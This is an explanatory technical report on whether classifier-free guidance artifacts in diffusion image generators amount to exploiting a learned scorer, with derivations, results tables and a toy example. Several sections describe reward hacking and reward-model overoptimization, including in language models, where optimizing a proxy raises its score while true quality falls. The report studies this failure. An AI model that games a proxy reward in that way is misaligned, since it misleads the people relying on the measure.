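# Classifier-free guidance artifacts and the exploitation of learned scorers

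## What guidance does, and what it means to exploit a scorer

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) is the standard way to make diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator, follow their prompts. At each step of generating an image, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampling program exaggerates the difference between them. Moderate exaggeration gives sharper images that fit the prompt better, but large exaggeration gives garish colours, distorted shapes, and images that look alike.

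Engineers see similar damage when they optimize image generators against a learned scorer, a separate model that gives each image a numerical score for quality or fit. The usual explanation is that the generator has come to produce images that the scorer overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize it. It is less clear whether the same explanation applies to CFG, because CFG uses no separate scorer. The answer determines whether engineers should improve a scorer or the sampling procedure.

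### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes a training procedure that mixes a random amount of noise into a real image, has a neural network called the denoiser predict the noise, and penalizes the squared error. Since subtracting the noise recovers the clean image, a prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) lists five such prediction targets and gives the conversions between them.

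A very noisy image could have come from many different clean ones. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, as *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains, so from pure noise the denoiser can return only a blur. Sampling therefore proceeds in small steps. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes a deterministic version, which starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves the noisy image part of the way towards the denoiser's prediction of the clean image. In the simplest form of the step, going from noise level 10 to noise level 9 covers a tenth of the distance. Fewer clean images are then consistent with the result, so the next prediction is a little more definite. Dhariwal and Nichol mostly used 250 steps for their models of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into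 classes.

The direction of each step has a statistical meaning. Write p(x) for the density of noisy images at noise level σ, that is, how probable each noisy image x is. The score function is the gradient of the logarithm of that density, ∇ log p(x): an arrow pointing the way in which the image becomes more probable fastest. For a denoiser D,

∇ log p(x) ≈ (D(x) − x) / σ²

which is the arrow from the noisy image to the guessed clean one, rescaled. The sign is ≈ because the network never learns its task perfectly.

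The score function gives a direction, with one component for every colour value of every pixel, based on how common images are in the training data. Despite its name, it does not grade images. A learned scorer gives a single number per image, but the gradient of that number is also a direction, and guidance adds the two directions together.

### Two ways of guiding

In most generators, a conditional denoiser receives the noisy image and a condition c, which is either a class label or a text prompt. Plain conditional sampling often produces disappointing images, which Karras and colleagues attribute to the approximation errors of networks of limited size.

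Dhariwal and Nichol's remedy was classifier guidance. They trained a separate classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate p(c|x), the probability of class c given the noisy image x, and at each step they added its gradient:

guided direction = ∇ log p(x) + s ∇ log p(c|x)

At scale s = 1, the classifier assigned the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. A larger s raised the probability to nearly 100%, and the images matched the class. Adding the same gradient term to a conditional denoiser worked best. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this term the "adversarial gradient". The name fits because people who want to fool a classifier follow the same gradient.

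CFG removes the classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the label for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. At each sampling step the program runs the network twice and combines the results:

guided prediction = unconditional + γ (conditional − unconditional)

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) used this form for an early text-to-image model. The bracket is the difference term and γ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write w for γ − 1.) At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 the result is plain conditional sampling, and above 1 the formula extrapolates beyond the conditional prediction. For example, if the unconditional prediction for a pixel's brightness is 0.50 and the conditional one is 0.55, the guided value at γ = 4 is 0.70, which is higher than either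 prediction.

A classifier is still hiding in this formula, and Bayes' rule brings it out:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / p(x)

Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x. The prior p(c) does not depend on x and drops out, which leaves

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is the difference term, written with score functions. If both denoisers were exact, CFG would be classifier guidance with a classifier that nobody trained, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x). This is the implicit classifier. Putting it back into the guidance formula gives

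∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(c|x)
= ∇ log p(x|c) + (γ − 1) ∇ log p(c|x)
= ∇ log [ p(x|c) p(c|x)^(γ − 1) ]

The tilted distribution is the density proportional to the last bracket. Suppose two images are equally probable given the prompt, but the implicit classifier assigns the prompt a probability of 0.9 for the first image and 0.6 for the second. At γ = 1 the images stay equally probable. At γ = 4 the first is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as probable as the second, and at γ = 8 it is about 17 times as probable. Increasing γ therefore favors images that unmistakably match the prompt over images that match it less distinctly.

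The derivation assumes exact denoisers. Real denoisers are inexact, so the difference term is not in general the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans took this as a reason not to regard CFG as an attack on a classifier. Even with exact denoisers, solving the guided equation does not produce samples from the tilted distribution, as Karras and colleagues point out.

### The symptoms and the usual measurements

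High guidance scales cause three problems. Colours become oversaturated; Ho and Salimans noted the saturated colours of their own samples at γ = 4. Variety shrinks, so a hundred requests for the same breed of dog return much the same dog in much the same pose. Images also become distorted. Karras and colleagues describe skewed and overly simplified compositions, while Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, show in a simple mathematical model that guidance exaggerates class-specific features, though they still call guidance poorly understood. High scales remain in common use because, up to a point, they greatly improve image quality.

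Researchers mostly track these effects with two automatic measures, FID and Inception Score. Both use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and both are computed over a set of images rather than a single one.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a paper on an older family of generators. The procedure feeds real and generated images through Inception, records the activations of an inner layer, and summarizes each set by a mean and a covariance, as though it were Gaussian. With m and C for the generated images and m′ and C′ for the real ones,

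FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2 (C C′)^½ )

Lower is better. Lost variety raises the number, because the spread of the generated images no longer matches that of the real ones.

Inception Score compares the classifier's probabilities for each image with its average probabilities over the whole set. The score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the set covers many classes. It does not measure variety within a class, so, as Dhariwal and Nichol note, a generator that had memorized a small part of the training data could still score well.

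They also report precision, the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Their classifier-guidance results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels show how these measures diverge. The third column, added here, gives the γ each setting would correspond to if every network were exact.

| Denoiser | Classifier scale s | Equivalent γ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
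|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the conditional denoiser, going from scale 1 to scale 10 raises Inception Score by half and nearly doubles FID, so the images improve by the first metric and worsen by the second. Inception Score is a poor measure here because it rewards confident classification, which guidance pushes images towards. Scores from a person or model independent of the optimization would be stronger evidence. FID is only partly independent, because its features come from a classifier trained on the same classes.

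In theory, the two rows with γ = 1 describe the same distribution, since p(x) times p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c). Yet FID is 33.03 for one and 10.94 for the other. The gap must come from errors in the learned networks or from approximations in the sampling steps. The figures alone can't show how much each contributes, but they do show that a learned classifier's gradient can be a poor substitute for conditioning, even at γ = 1.

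### Two senses of a Goodhart failure

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, generalize this to any case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They are concerned with metrics that people push until further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". They concede that loose usage has left the term's meaning ambiguous, and two senses need separating here.

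In the narrow sense the measure has errors, and optimization finds them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking along these lines: optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. Their formal condition compares two policies, π and π′, where a policy is any rule for acting and J is the average reward it earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some pair of policies exists with

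J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy, but lower under the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are reversed in this way, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

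Such harmless proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one is constant or both rank every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result for any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly one with room to move in every direction. An image generator can be treated as a policy with a single action, outputting an image, so nearly every imperfect scorer can be exploited by some generator. This doesn't show that exploitation caused any particular artifact. Raising γ moves the generator along only one path through the possible policies, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that path leads to exploiting the scorer's errors.

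Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the narrow failure, in language models rather than image generators. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and on those labels they trained smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy rates highest. The proxy's number kept going up while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n the gold reward followed

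R(d) = d (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted this form on values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it at up to 60,000, where it held.

They also consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Selecting on this proxy would partly select for noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must grow or change character in the region where the optimization ends up.

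In the broad sense, a scorer can be exploited even if it makes no errors. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an engineer who uses a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills. If enough are built, the windmills themselves slow the wind, so the old relationship fails even though the engineer had understood it correctly. Similarly, an image classifier could be exploited even if it returned the true probability that a picture shows a malamute. The picture with the highest score would be the one least likely to be taken for a husky. That picture need not be the most natural or attractive one of a malamute, and it could be a caricature.

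The broad sense covers almost any disappointing result of optimization, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the narrow one. Calling CFG artifacts Goodhart failures in the broad sense is a modest claim, but calling them that in the narrow sense is a claim about their causes, which experiments can check.

### Four questions for each case

None of these works offers a test for guided image generators. This report uses its own working test, the four questions below, and applies it to every case that follows.

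1. **Does the procedure climb a scorer?** There has to be some function that gives an image a number, and the procedure has to push that number up. Classifier guidance plainly qualifies, as does fine-tuning a generator against a preference model. For CFG the only candidate is the implicit classifier, which with real networks may not exist as a function at all.

2. **Does the scorer's number rise while the samples get worse?** Both halves need evidence, and the second needs an independent judge. Authors differ on how much worse is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) counts as overoptimization only the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, and calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law. That stricter standard is the safer one for images, because quality that merely levels off may have reached the generator's limit.

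3. **Would a perfect scorer remove the failure?** "Perfect" means here that the scorer returns exactly the quantity it was trained to estimate: the true class probability for a classifier, or people's actual preferences for a preference model. If perfection would cure the problem, the failure is narrow. If not, it is at most broad. Nobody has a perfect scorer, but a better one gives a hint. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced the guiding classifier with one trained to withstand adversarial attacks. FID improved, and human raters who saw pairs of images made from the same label and random seed clearly preferred the new ones. Some of what was wrong with ordinary classifier guidance therefore lay in the classifier. Loss of variety is harder to blame on a scorer's errors. A scorer looks at one image at a time and cannot register that the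 last fifty were the same, so even a perfect one, climbed hard enough, will tend to narrow the range.

4. **Would a different sampler, with the scorer left as it is, remove the failure?** If so, the fault lies at least partly in the route that sampling took. The catch is that a gentler sampler may seem to cure a problem when it only optimizes less. Gao and colleagues ran into a version of this when they penalized their models for straying from the starting point. The penalty did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance and had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. A fair comparison therefore keeps the guidance scale fixed or, better still, the scorer's number. If the artifact disappears while that number stays just as high, the scorer's errors cannot have been enough to cause it.

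## The ImageNet experiments that introduced classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans developed CFG partly to find out whether classifier guidance improved FID and Inception Score without making better pictures. Both metrics depend on a classifier, and classifier guidance follows the same gradient as attacks on classifiers, so it might improve the scores by confusing classifiers. GANs, older generators trained to fool a second network, already scored well on these metrics, which added to the suspicion. Ho and Salimans therefore removed the classifier from guidance and checked whether the scores still improved.

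### The results at 128 pixels

They trained diffusion models on ImageNet at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels, using Dhariwal and Nichol's network architecture and settings. At each guidance scale from γ = 1 to γ = 5 they generated 50,000 images and computed both measures. These are some of the results for 128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, with their w converted to γ:

| γ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
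| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106.12 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 207.98 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 3.0 | 15.93 | 377.37 |
| 4.0 | 19.77 | 407.44 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

A little guidance improves both measures. Between γ = 1 and γ = 1.3, FID falls by two thirds and Inception Score nearly doubles. With more guidance, Inception Score keeps rising through γ = 5, but FID gets worse. At γ = 2 FID is already worse than without guidance, and at γ = 5 it is almost nine times its best value. The 64-pixel models behave the same way, with their best FID at γ = 1.1.

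Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model had reached an FID of 2.97 at 128 pixels, and CFG did slightly better. But CFG runs the large network twice per step, so Ho and Salimans consider half as many steps the fair comparison for speed. At that setting, its best FID was 3.02. In both comparisons, CFG kept most of the gain from guidance without using a classifier.

### Why Ho and Salimans ruled out an attack

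Their argument runs as follows:

1. The CFG formula contains no classifier gradient. It combines two predictions from one denoiser.
2. A classifier's gradient is the gradient of a function, log p(c|x). The denoiser is an ordinary neural network that outputs an arrow for each noisy image, and nothing in its design forces those arrows to form the gradient of any function. In general, then, no classifier exists whose gradient equals the difference term.
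3. CFG therefore cannot be a gradient-based attack on a classifier. Since CFG improves FID and Inception Score anyway, a generator can do well on them without such an attack.

A map can illustrate the second step. If a function gives the height of the land, its gradient arrows point uphill, and anyone who walks around a loop climbs exactly as far as they descend. Arrows that circle a point, like wind around a storm, can't be the gradient of any height map, because a walker who followed them would always be going uphill and yet return to the start. Mathematicians call a field of arrows conservative if it is the gradient of some height map.

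Ho and Salimans conclude that the procedure is "not adversarial against image classifiers using classifier gradients". This is convincing for external classifiers, because CFG never uses one. It rules out one explanation of the improvement at γ = 1.3, but it has less bearing on the damage at γ = 5 and leaves open whether CFG exploits the implicit classifier.

### Climbing without a gradient

A procedure can exploit a scorer without following any gradient, as best-of-n sampling did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The comparison with CFG is limited because best-of-n computes a score and CFG never does, but following the difference term might still increase some uncomputed score.

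To lead uphill, a direction only has to make an angle of less than 90° with the gradient. A hiker who drifts sideways still gains height. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) uses a standard tool, the Helmholtz decomposition, to separate the climb from the drift. It splits a learned score function s into

s = ∇Φ + r, with ∇·r = 0

where Φ is an ordinary function and r is circulation. Applying the same split to the conditional and unconditional predictions, both written as score functions, and subtracting gives

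difference term = ∇(Φ_c − Φ_u) + (r_c − r_u)

CFG therefore has a candidate scorer, Φ_c − Φ_u, even when no classifier's gradient matches the difference term exactly. With exact denoisers, the circulation vanishes and the candidate equals log p(c|x) up to a constant. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes how to extract such functions in practice by projecting a pre-trained model's score function onto a gradient field.

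The circulation may also be harmless. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, use a slightly different split, in which r satisfies

∇·r + r·∇ log p = 0

Such an r moves individual images without changing the overall distribution, so sampling is exact whenever the gradient part equals the true score function, whatever r is. Whether a model is a gradient therefore doesn't determine how well it samples. But the theorem only covers sampling without guidance. CFG multiplies r_c − r_u by γ, and a circulation that leaves one distribution unchanged can distort another.

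### How close is the difference term to a gradient?

If the denoisers were nearly exact, one might expect the difference term to be nearly a classifier gradient. Under mild conditions, a field is conservative, meaning it is the gradient of some function, exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric, so the usual test is to check that symmetry. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how fast each output pixel changes with each input pixel. *Denoising* (2024) lists this symmetry among the properties of an ideal denoiser. *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models* (2024) reports that the symmetry did not hold in a check on random pairs of pixels in a trained model.

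The departure is small for a single network. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, measured the average of

‖J − Jᵀ‖² / (4‖J‖²)

which is 0 for a conservative field and at most 1. An unconstrained network came out at 0.0007 on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels and at 0.0019 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Since the measure squares sizes, the asymmetric part is about 3% of J in the first case and 4% in the second. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) reports a small but nonzero departure for networks trained on physics simulations too.

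The second step of the argument may matter more than these figures suggest, because CFG uses the difference between two predictions that can be almost identical. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) shows an example in which the difference between the two denoised images is magnified 500 times. Subtracting one prediction from the other removes most of what they share but keeps any errors they don't share. Suppose the symmetric parts of the conditional and unconditional Jacobians differ by 1% of the Jacobians' size, and the asymmetric part of each is 3%. If the two asymmetric parts are unrelated, they differ by about 4%, far more than the symmetric parts do. If they are the same, which is plausible when one network makes both predictions, they cancel. Chao and colleagues measured single score functions, so their figures can't show which happens.

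More generally, if the conditional prediction is off by e_c and the unconditional one by e_u, the difference term is off by e_c − e_u. The difference term is close to a classifier gradient only if this error is small compared with the term itself, and a denoiser can be excellent by ordinary standards without meeting this condition. Training also keeps errors small only on average over noisy versions of real images, and strong guidance may take the sampler to images unlike any of those.

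A conservative difference term would not prove much about quality, because it could be the exact gradient of an inaccurate classifier, which is the classic setting for exploitation. An accurate classifier's gradient with some circulation added would be less worrying, even though it would not be conservative and would therefore break the rule that Ho and Salimans rely on.

Running CFG with denoisers that are gradients by construction would directly test the objection by showing whether the artifacts remain. The evidence from unguided sampling is mixed. According to Horvat and Pfister, Salimans and Ho found in 2021 that constrained and unconstrained networks generated images of similar quality. Chao and colleagues got much worse images from a constrained network, with an FID of 16.66 on CIFAR-10 against 7.48 for an unconstrained one. When they instead penalized asymmetry during training, they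 more than halved it, and FID changed only from 7.48 to 7.21. Circulation therefore seems to have little effect on unguided samples, and it would be surprising if it alone kept CFG from behaving like classifier guidance.

### The generator as a classifier

The opposing reading is that the implicit classifier is itself a learned scorer, and that CFG pushes samples toward higher scores, perhaps exploiting the classifier. For this to be plausible, the classifier should at least be able to identify what is in an image.

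Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed that it can. Their method, Diffusion Classifier, needs no further training. It adds noise to a picture, has the denoiser predict that noise once for each candidate label, and records the squared errors. It repeats this for many noise samples and noise levels, and the label with the lowest average error wins. Writing E(c) for the average error under label c, the class probabilities are

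p(c|x) = exp(−E(c)) / Σ exp(−E(c′))

where the sum runs over all labels c′. The errors vary wildly from one noise sample to the next, but the gap between two labels is much steadier, so Li and colleagues use the same noise for every label.

The same errors can also be used to estimate the implicit classifier's score, log p(x|c) − log p(x). If E(blank) is the error with the label blanked out, the estimate is E(blank) − E(c). The score is high when giving the model the label makes the image easier to denoise.

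Li and colleagues compared a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet with ordinary classifiers trained on the same data. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got them wrong.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 |
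| Diffusion Classifier, 256 pixels | 77.5 | 20.0 |
| Diffusion Classifier, 512 pixels | 79.1 | 30.2 |

The diffusion model is about as accurate as a good conventional classifier trained on the same data, and at 512 pixels it does better on the hard photographs. Li and colleagues caution that this may be partly because its mistakes are less similar to those of the ResNet-50 used to select those photographs.

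Text-to-image models classify less accurately without task-specific training. Stable Diffusion chose the right name from the thousand ImageNet classes 61.4% of the time. A small version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 58.2%, and a larger one scored 76.8%. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) raises Stable Diffusion's figure to 71.44%, but it also uses a separate vision model, so the improvement can't be credited to the denoiser alone. Accuracy can also vary between parts of the same generator. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) uses only the 64-pixel stage of Google's Imagen because the high-resolution stages classified poorly.

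Class probabilities for the current noisy image can also be estimated during sampling, using a formula from *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) that relies on the diffusion model's own errors.

There are still good reasons not to equate the implicit classifier with a scorer such as CLIP. It isn't a separate model, so nobody can replace it without changing the generator. CFG also never computes the classifier's score. With imperfect networks, CFG's difference term differs from the gradient of the score Li and colleagues compute. Computing that gradient would require differentiating through the denoiser, whereas CFG only subtracts two outputs. The most accurate way to compute the score also departs from theory. Weighting all noise levels equally gave 77.5% accuracy at 256 pixels, compared with 71.6% for the weights in the exact likelihood bound.

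Ho and Salimans also warn that a classifier derived from a generative model by Bayes' rule loses all guarantees of performance when the generative model is wrong in some respect. They meant this as a reason to be surprised that CFG works. It also helps the opposing reading, since optimization could exploit a scorer without guarantees.

On balance, the implicit classifier can reasonably be called a learned scorer, though it is part of the generator and CFG follows its gradient only approximately. Its high accuracy doesn't show whether CFG exploits it, because accuracy on real photographs, even hard ones, is little evidence of accuracy on images optimized for a high score. Ordinary classifiers are also accurate on photographs, yet attackers fool them easily.

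### Guidance from the classifier's side

Zhao and Schwing (2026), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, compared classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance directly. Their simplest dataset was points on a line in two clusters, one for each class, centred at −1 and +1. Classifier guidance pushed samples away from the decision boundary, the point near zero where the classifier is undecided, and a larger guidance scale pushed them harder. When they replaced the classifier but kept the same diffusion model and starting noise, the samples' paths changed completely.

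CFG also bent the paths away from the boundary. It was more sensitive than classifier guidance, with clear distortion at γ = 2.5, while classifier guidance at scale 4 caused only minor changes. Zhao and Schwing hypothesize that blanking out labels during training is responsible.

This weakens Ho and Salimans's claim that CFG's steps do not resemble classifier gradients at all. It can't test their mathematical objection, though, because every continuous field on a line is the derivative of some function, so circulation needs at least two dimensions.

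Zhao and Schwing also found that a conditional denoiser and an unconditional one with a classifier at scale 1 took different paths, though in theory they should agree. They attribute the difference to Dhariwal and Nichol's assumption, in their derivation, that noise affects an image in the same way whatever its class. But standard training adds noise without regard to class, so the assumption holds by construction. Network errors or approximate sampling steps are more likely causes, as they are for the similar gap in Dhariwal and Nichol's results.

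For real images the evidence is indirect. Zhao and Schwing reasoned that if poor samples cluster near decision boundaries, moving them towards real data should improve quality. They trained a second model to shift each generated image towards one of its nearest real neighbours. On CIFAR-10 at γ = 2.75, this reduced FID from 10.75 to 6.18. On ImageNet at 512 pixels the results were unsatisfactory, which they attribute to the difficulty of defining a good distance between images. Even the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that poor samples cluster near boundaries, because pulling samples towards real images should improve FID wherever the bad ones are, including those that guidance had pushed too far from the boundary.

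### The four questions

The procedure approximately climbs the score that the implicit classifier assigns to an image. The difference term points in the direction that increases this score, to the extent that the denoisers are accurate. A direct check would be to compute the score for samples at each γ and see whether it keeps rising. Ho and Salimans report Inception Score, which comes from a different classifier.

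As the guidance scale γ increases from 1.3 to 5, Inception Score rises from 158 to 421 while FID worsens from 2.43 to 21.53. If Inception Score is the measure and resemblance to real images is the goal, this is a Goodhart failure in the broad sense. It doesn't show that individual images got worse, because lost variety alone raises FID. Ho and Salimans looked at their samples and thought the fidelity of individual images increased with guidance, but they had no independent judges. The same pattern occurs in BigGAN-deep, a GAN that doesn't use a scorer during sampling. It can trade variety for fidelity by drawing its random inputs from a narrower range. Its highest Inception Score is 253, with an FID of 25, compared with 124.5 and 5.7 at its standard setting.

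Strong guidance would probably reduce variety even with a perfect scorer. Ho and Salimans computed the tilted distribution numerically for three classes with known densities, so no learned classifier was involved, and strong guidance still squeezed each class into a smaller region. Their 64-pixel models also give mild evidence that denoiser errors don't cause most of the deterioration in FID. One model saw blank labels in 10% of its training examples and another in 50%, and the second was slightly worse without guidance, with an FID of 2.21 against 1.80. To reach an Inception Score of about 225, the first needed γ = 3 and the second γ = 5, but their FIDs at that point were nearly equal, at 21.03 and 21.48. If denoiser errors were the main cause, the gap would probably be bigger. The evidence is only mild because the two models are not very different in quality.

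Taking smaller sampling steps, with the scorer unchanged, does not remove the failure. At γ = 5, FID was 21.55 with 128 steps, 21.53 with 256 and 21.45 with 1,024. The comparison is fair because the guidance scale was fixed and Inception Score stayed within about three points, so coarse steps cannot explain the high FID. Ho and Salimans did not try changing the guided prediction itself, so their results don't show whether that would remove the failure.

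## Two classes on a line, with no learning error

Trained networks always make errors, so this section uses an example with exact formulas to show what CFG would do with a perfect implicit classifier. Let an image be a single number x. Half of all images belong to a first class, N(−2, 1), a bell curve with mean −2 and variance 1, and the other half to a second class, N(2, 1). The task is to generate images of the second class with CFG at γ = 7.5. Both denoisers are exact, so the implicit classifier returns the true class probability.

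### The guided path

A noisy image at signal level α is α times a clean image plus √(1 − α²) times standard Gaussian noise. Sampling runs from pure noise at α = 0 to a clean image at α = 1. Each class has variance 1, so the noising process moves its centre without changing its width, and the noisy second class is N(2α, 1). Deterministic sampling with the label therefore moves every sample at the speed of that centre, dx/dα = 2.

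Without the label, the exact speed is the average of 2 and −2, weighted by the probabilities of the two classes given x. If q is the probability of the first class, the wrong one, then

q = 1 / (1 + exp(4αx))
unconditional speed = 2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q

Expressed as a speed, the difference term is 4q. CFG adds 7.5 times this to the unconditional speed:

dx/dα = (2 − 4q) + 7.5 × 4q = 2 + 26 / (1 + exp(4αx))

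A sample that clearly resembles the wrong class moves at speed 28, an undecided one at 15, and one that clearly resembles the right class at 2, the unguided speed. Solving the equation numerically for three starting noises gives these paths:

| Starting noise | Unguided, α = 0.25 | Guided, α = 0.25 | Unguided, final | Guided, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.1 |
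| 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3 | 4.7 |

The guided samples overshoot the class, and their spread halves. Samples that start from noise between −1 and 1 end up spanning 1 unit instead of 2. Deterministic sampling on a line keeps samples in order, so half of all guided samples finish above 4.1, where only about 2% of the real class lies.

Roughly nine tenths of the extra movement happens before α = 0.25. The noisy classes still overlap heavily then, so q is large and guidance has a strong effect. Later q falls almost to zero and the equation reduces to dx/dα = 2. From then on the sample moves at the same speed as the centre of its class, so the extra displacement is never corrected.

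The tilted distribution looks quite different. Its density is proportional to p(x|c) p(c|x)^6.5, and setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

x − 2 = 26 / (1 + exp(4x))

with the solution x ≈ 2.01. The peak hardly moves because the class probability is already 0.9997 at x = 2, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Tilting mainly trims the tail that faces the first class. At x = 4.1 the density of the class is about nine times lower than at its centre, in exchange for a rise of 0.0003 in class probability.

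*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) also uses a one-dimensional example with ideal denoisers, and calls CFG "strictly harmful" there. Turning guidance off at high noise levels fixed this. The same change works here. If guidance starts only at α = 0.5, a sample with starting noise 0 finishes at about 2.25 instead of 4.1.

### Two contrasts

Now move the class means to −0.5 and 0.5, so that the classes overlap even when the images are clean. The peak of the tilted distribution then satisfies

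x − 0.5 = 6.5 / (1 + exp(x))

which gives x ≈ 1.6. That is 1.1 standard deviations beyond the class mean, although the scorer is perfect and no sampler is involved yet. This is a failure in the broad sense only, like the malamute picture that comes out as a caricature. It is also an intended effect of raising γ, and only a lower γ would remove it. CFG goes further still, and takes a starting noise of 0 to about 2.5.

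For the second contrast, return to means of ±2 and suppose that a sampler draws exactly from the tilted distribution, but with a faulty scorer. Instead of log p(c|x) it returns log p(c|x) + 0.5x. The peak condition becomes

x − 2 = 6.5 × 0.5 + 26 / (1 + exp(4x))

and the peak moves to about 5.25, where the density of the class is some 200 times lower than at its centre. Between x = 2 and x = 5.25 the scorer's number rises by about 1.6, and practically all of the rise is error. Correcting the scorer brings the peak back to 2.01. This is a failure in the narrow sense.

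| Class means | Scorer | Sampling | Centre or peak of the samples | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | exact | CFG | 4.1 | exact sampling |
| ±0.5 | exact | exact | 1.6 | lower γ |
| ±2 | adds 0.5x | exact | 5.25 | correct scorer |

Ordinary tests of a classifier can miss this kind of fault, because guidance depends on the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to x rather than on the output itself. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) compares classifiers whose probabilities are about equally close to the truth but whose guidance errors differ substantially. The errors differ because small, rapid wiggles in a classifier's output barely affect its probabilities but can badly distort its gradient.

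### The four questions

In the main example, CFG does follow a scorer's gradient, because both denoisers are exact. The scorer's output rises while the samples get worse, as measured independently by the density of the real class. The rise is negligible for clean images but considerable at α = 0.25, where guidance raises the probability of the right class from 0.62 to 0.92 with a starting noise of 0. One could therefore still call the overshoot a Goodhart failure in the broad sense, with the noisy class probability as the measure. A narrow failure is impossible because the scorer has no errors to exploit.

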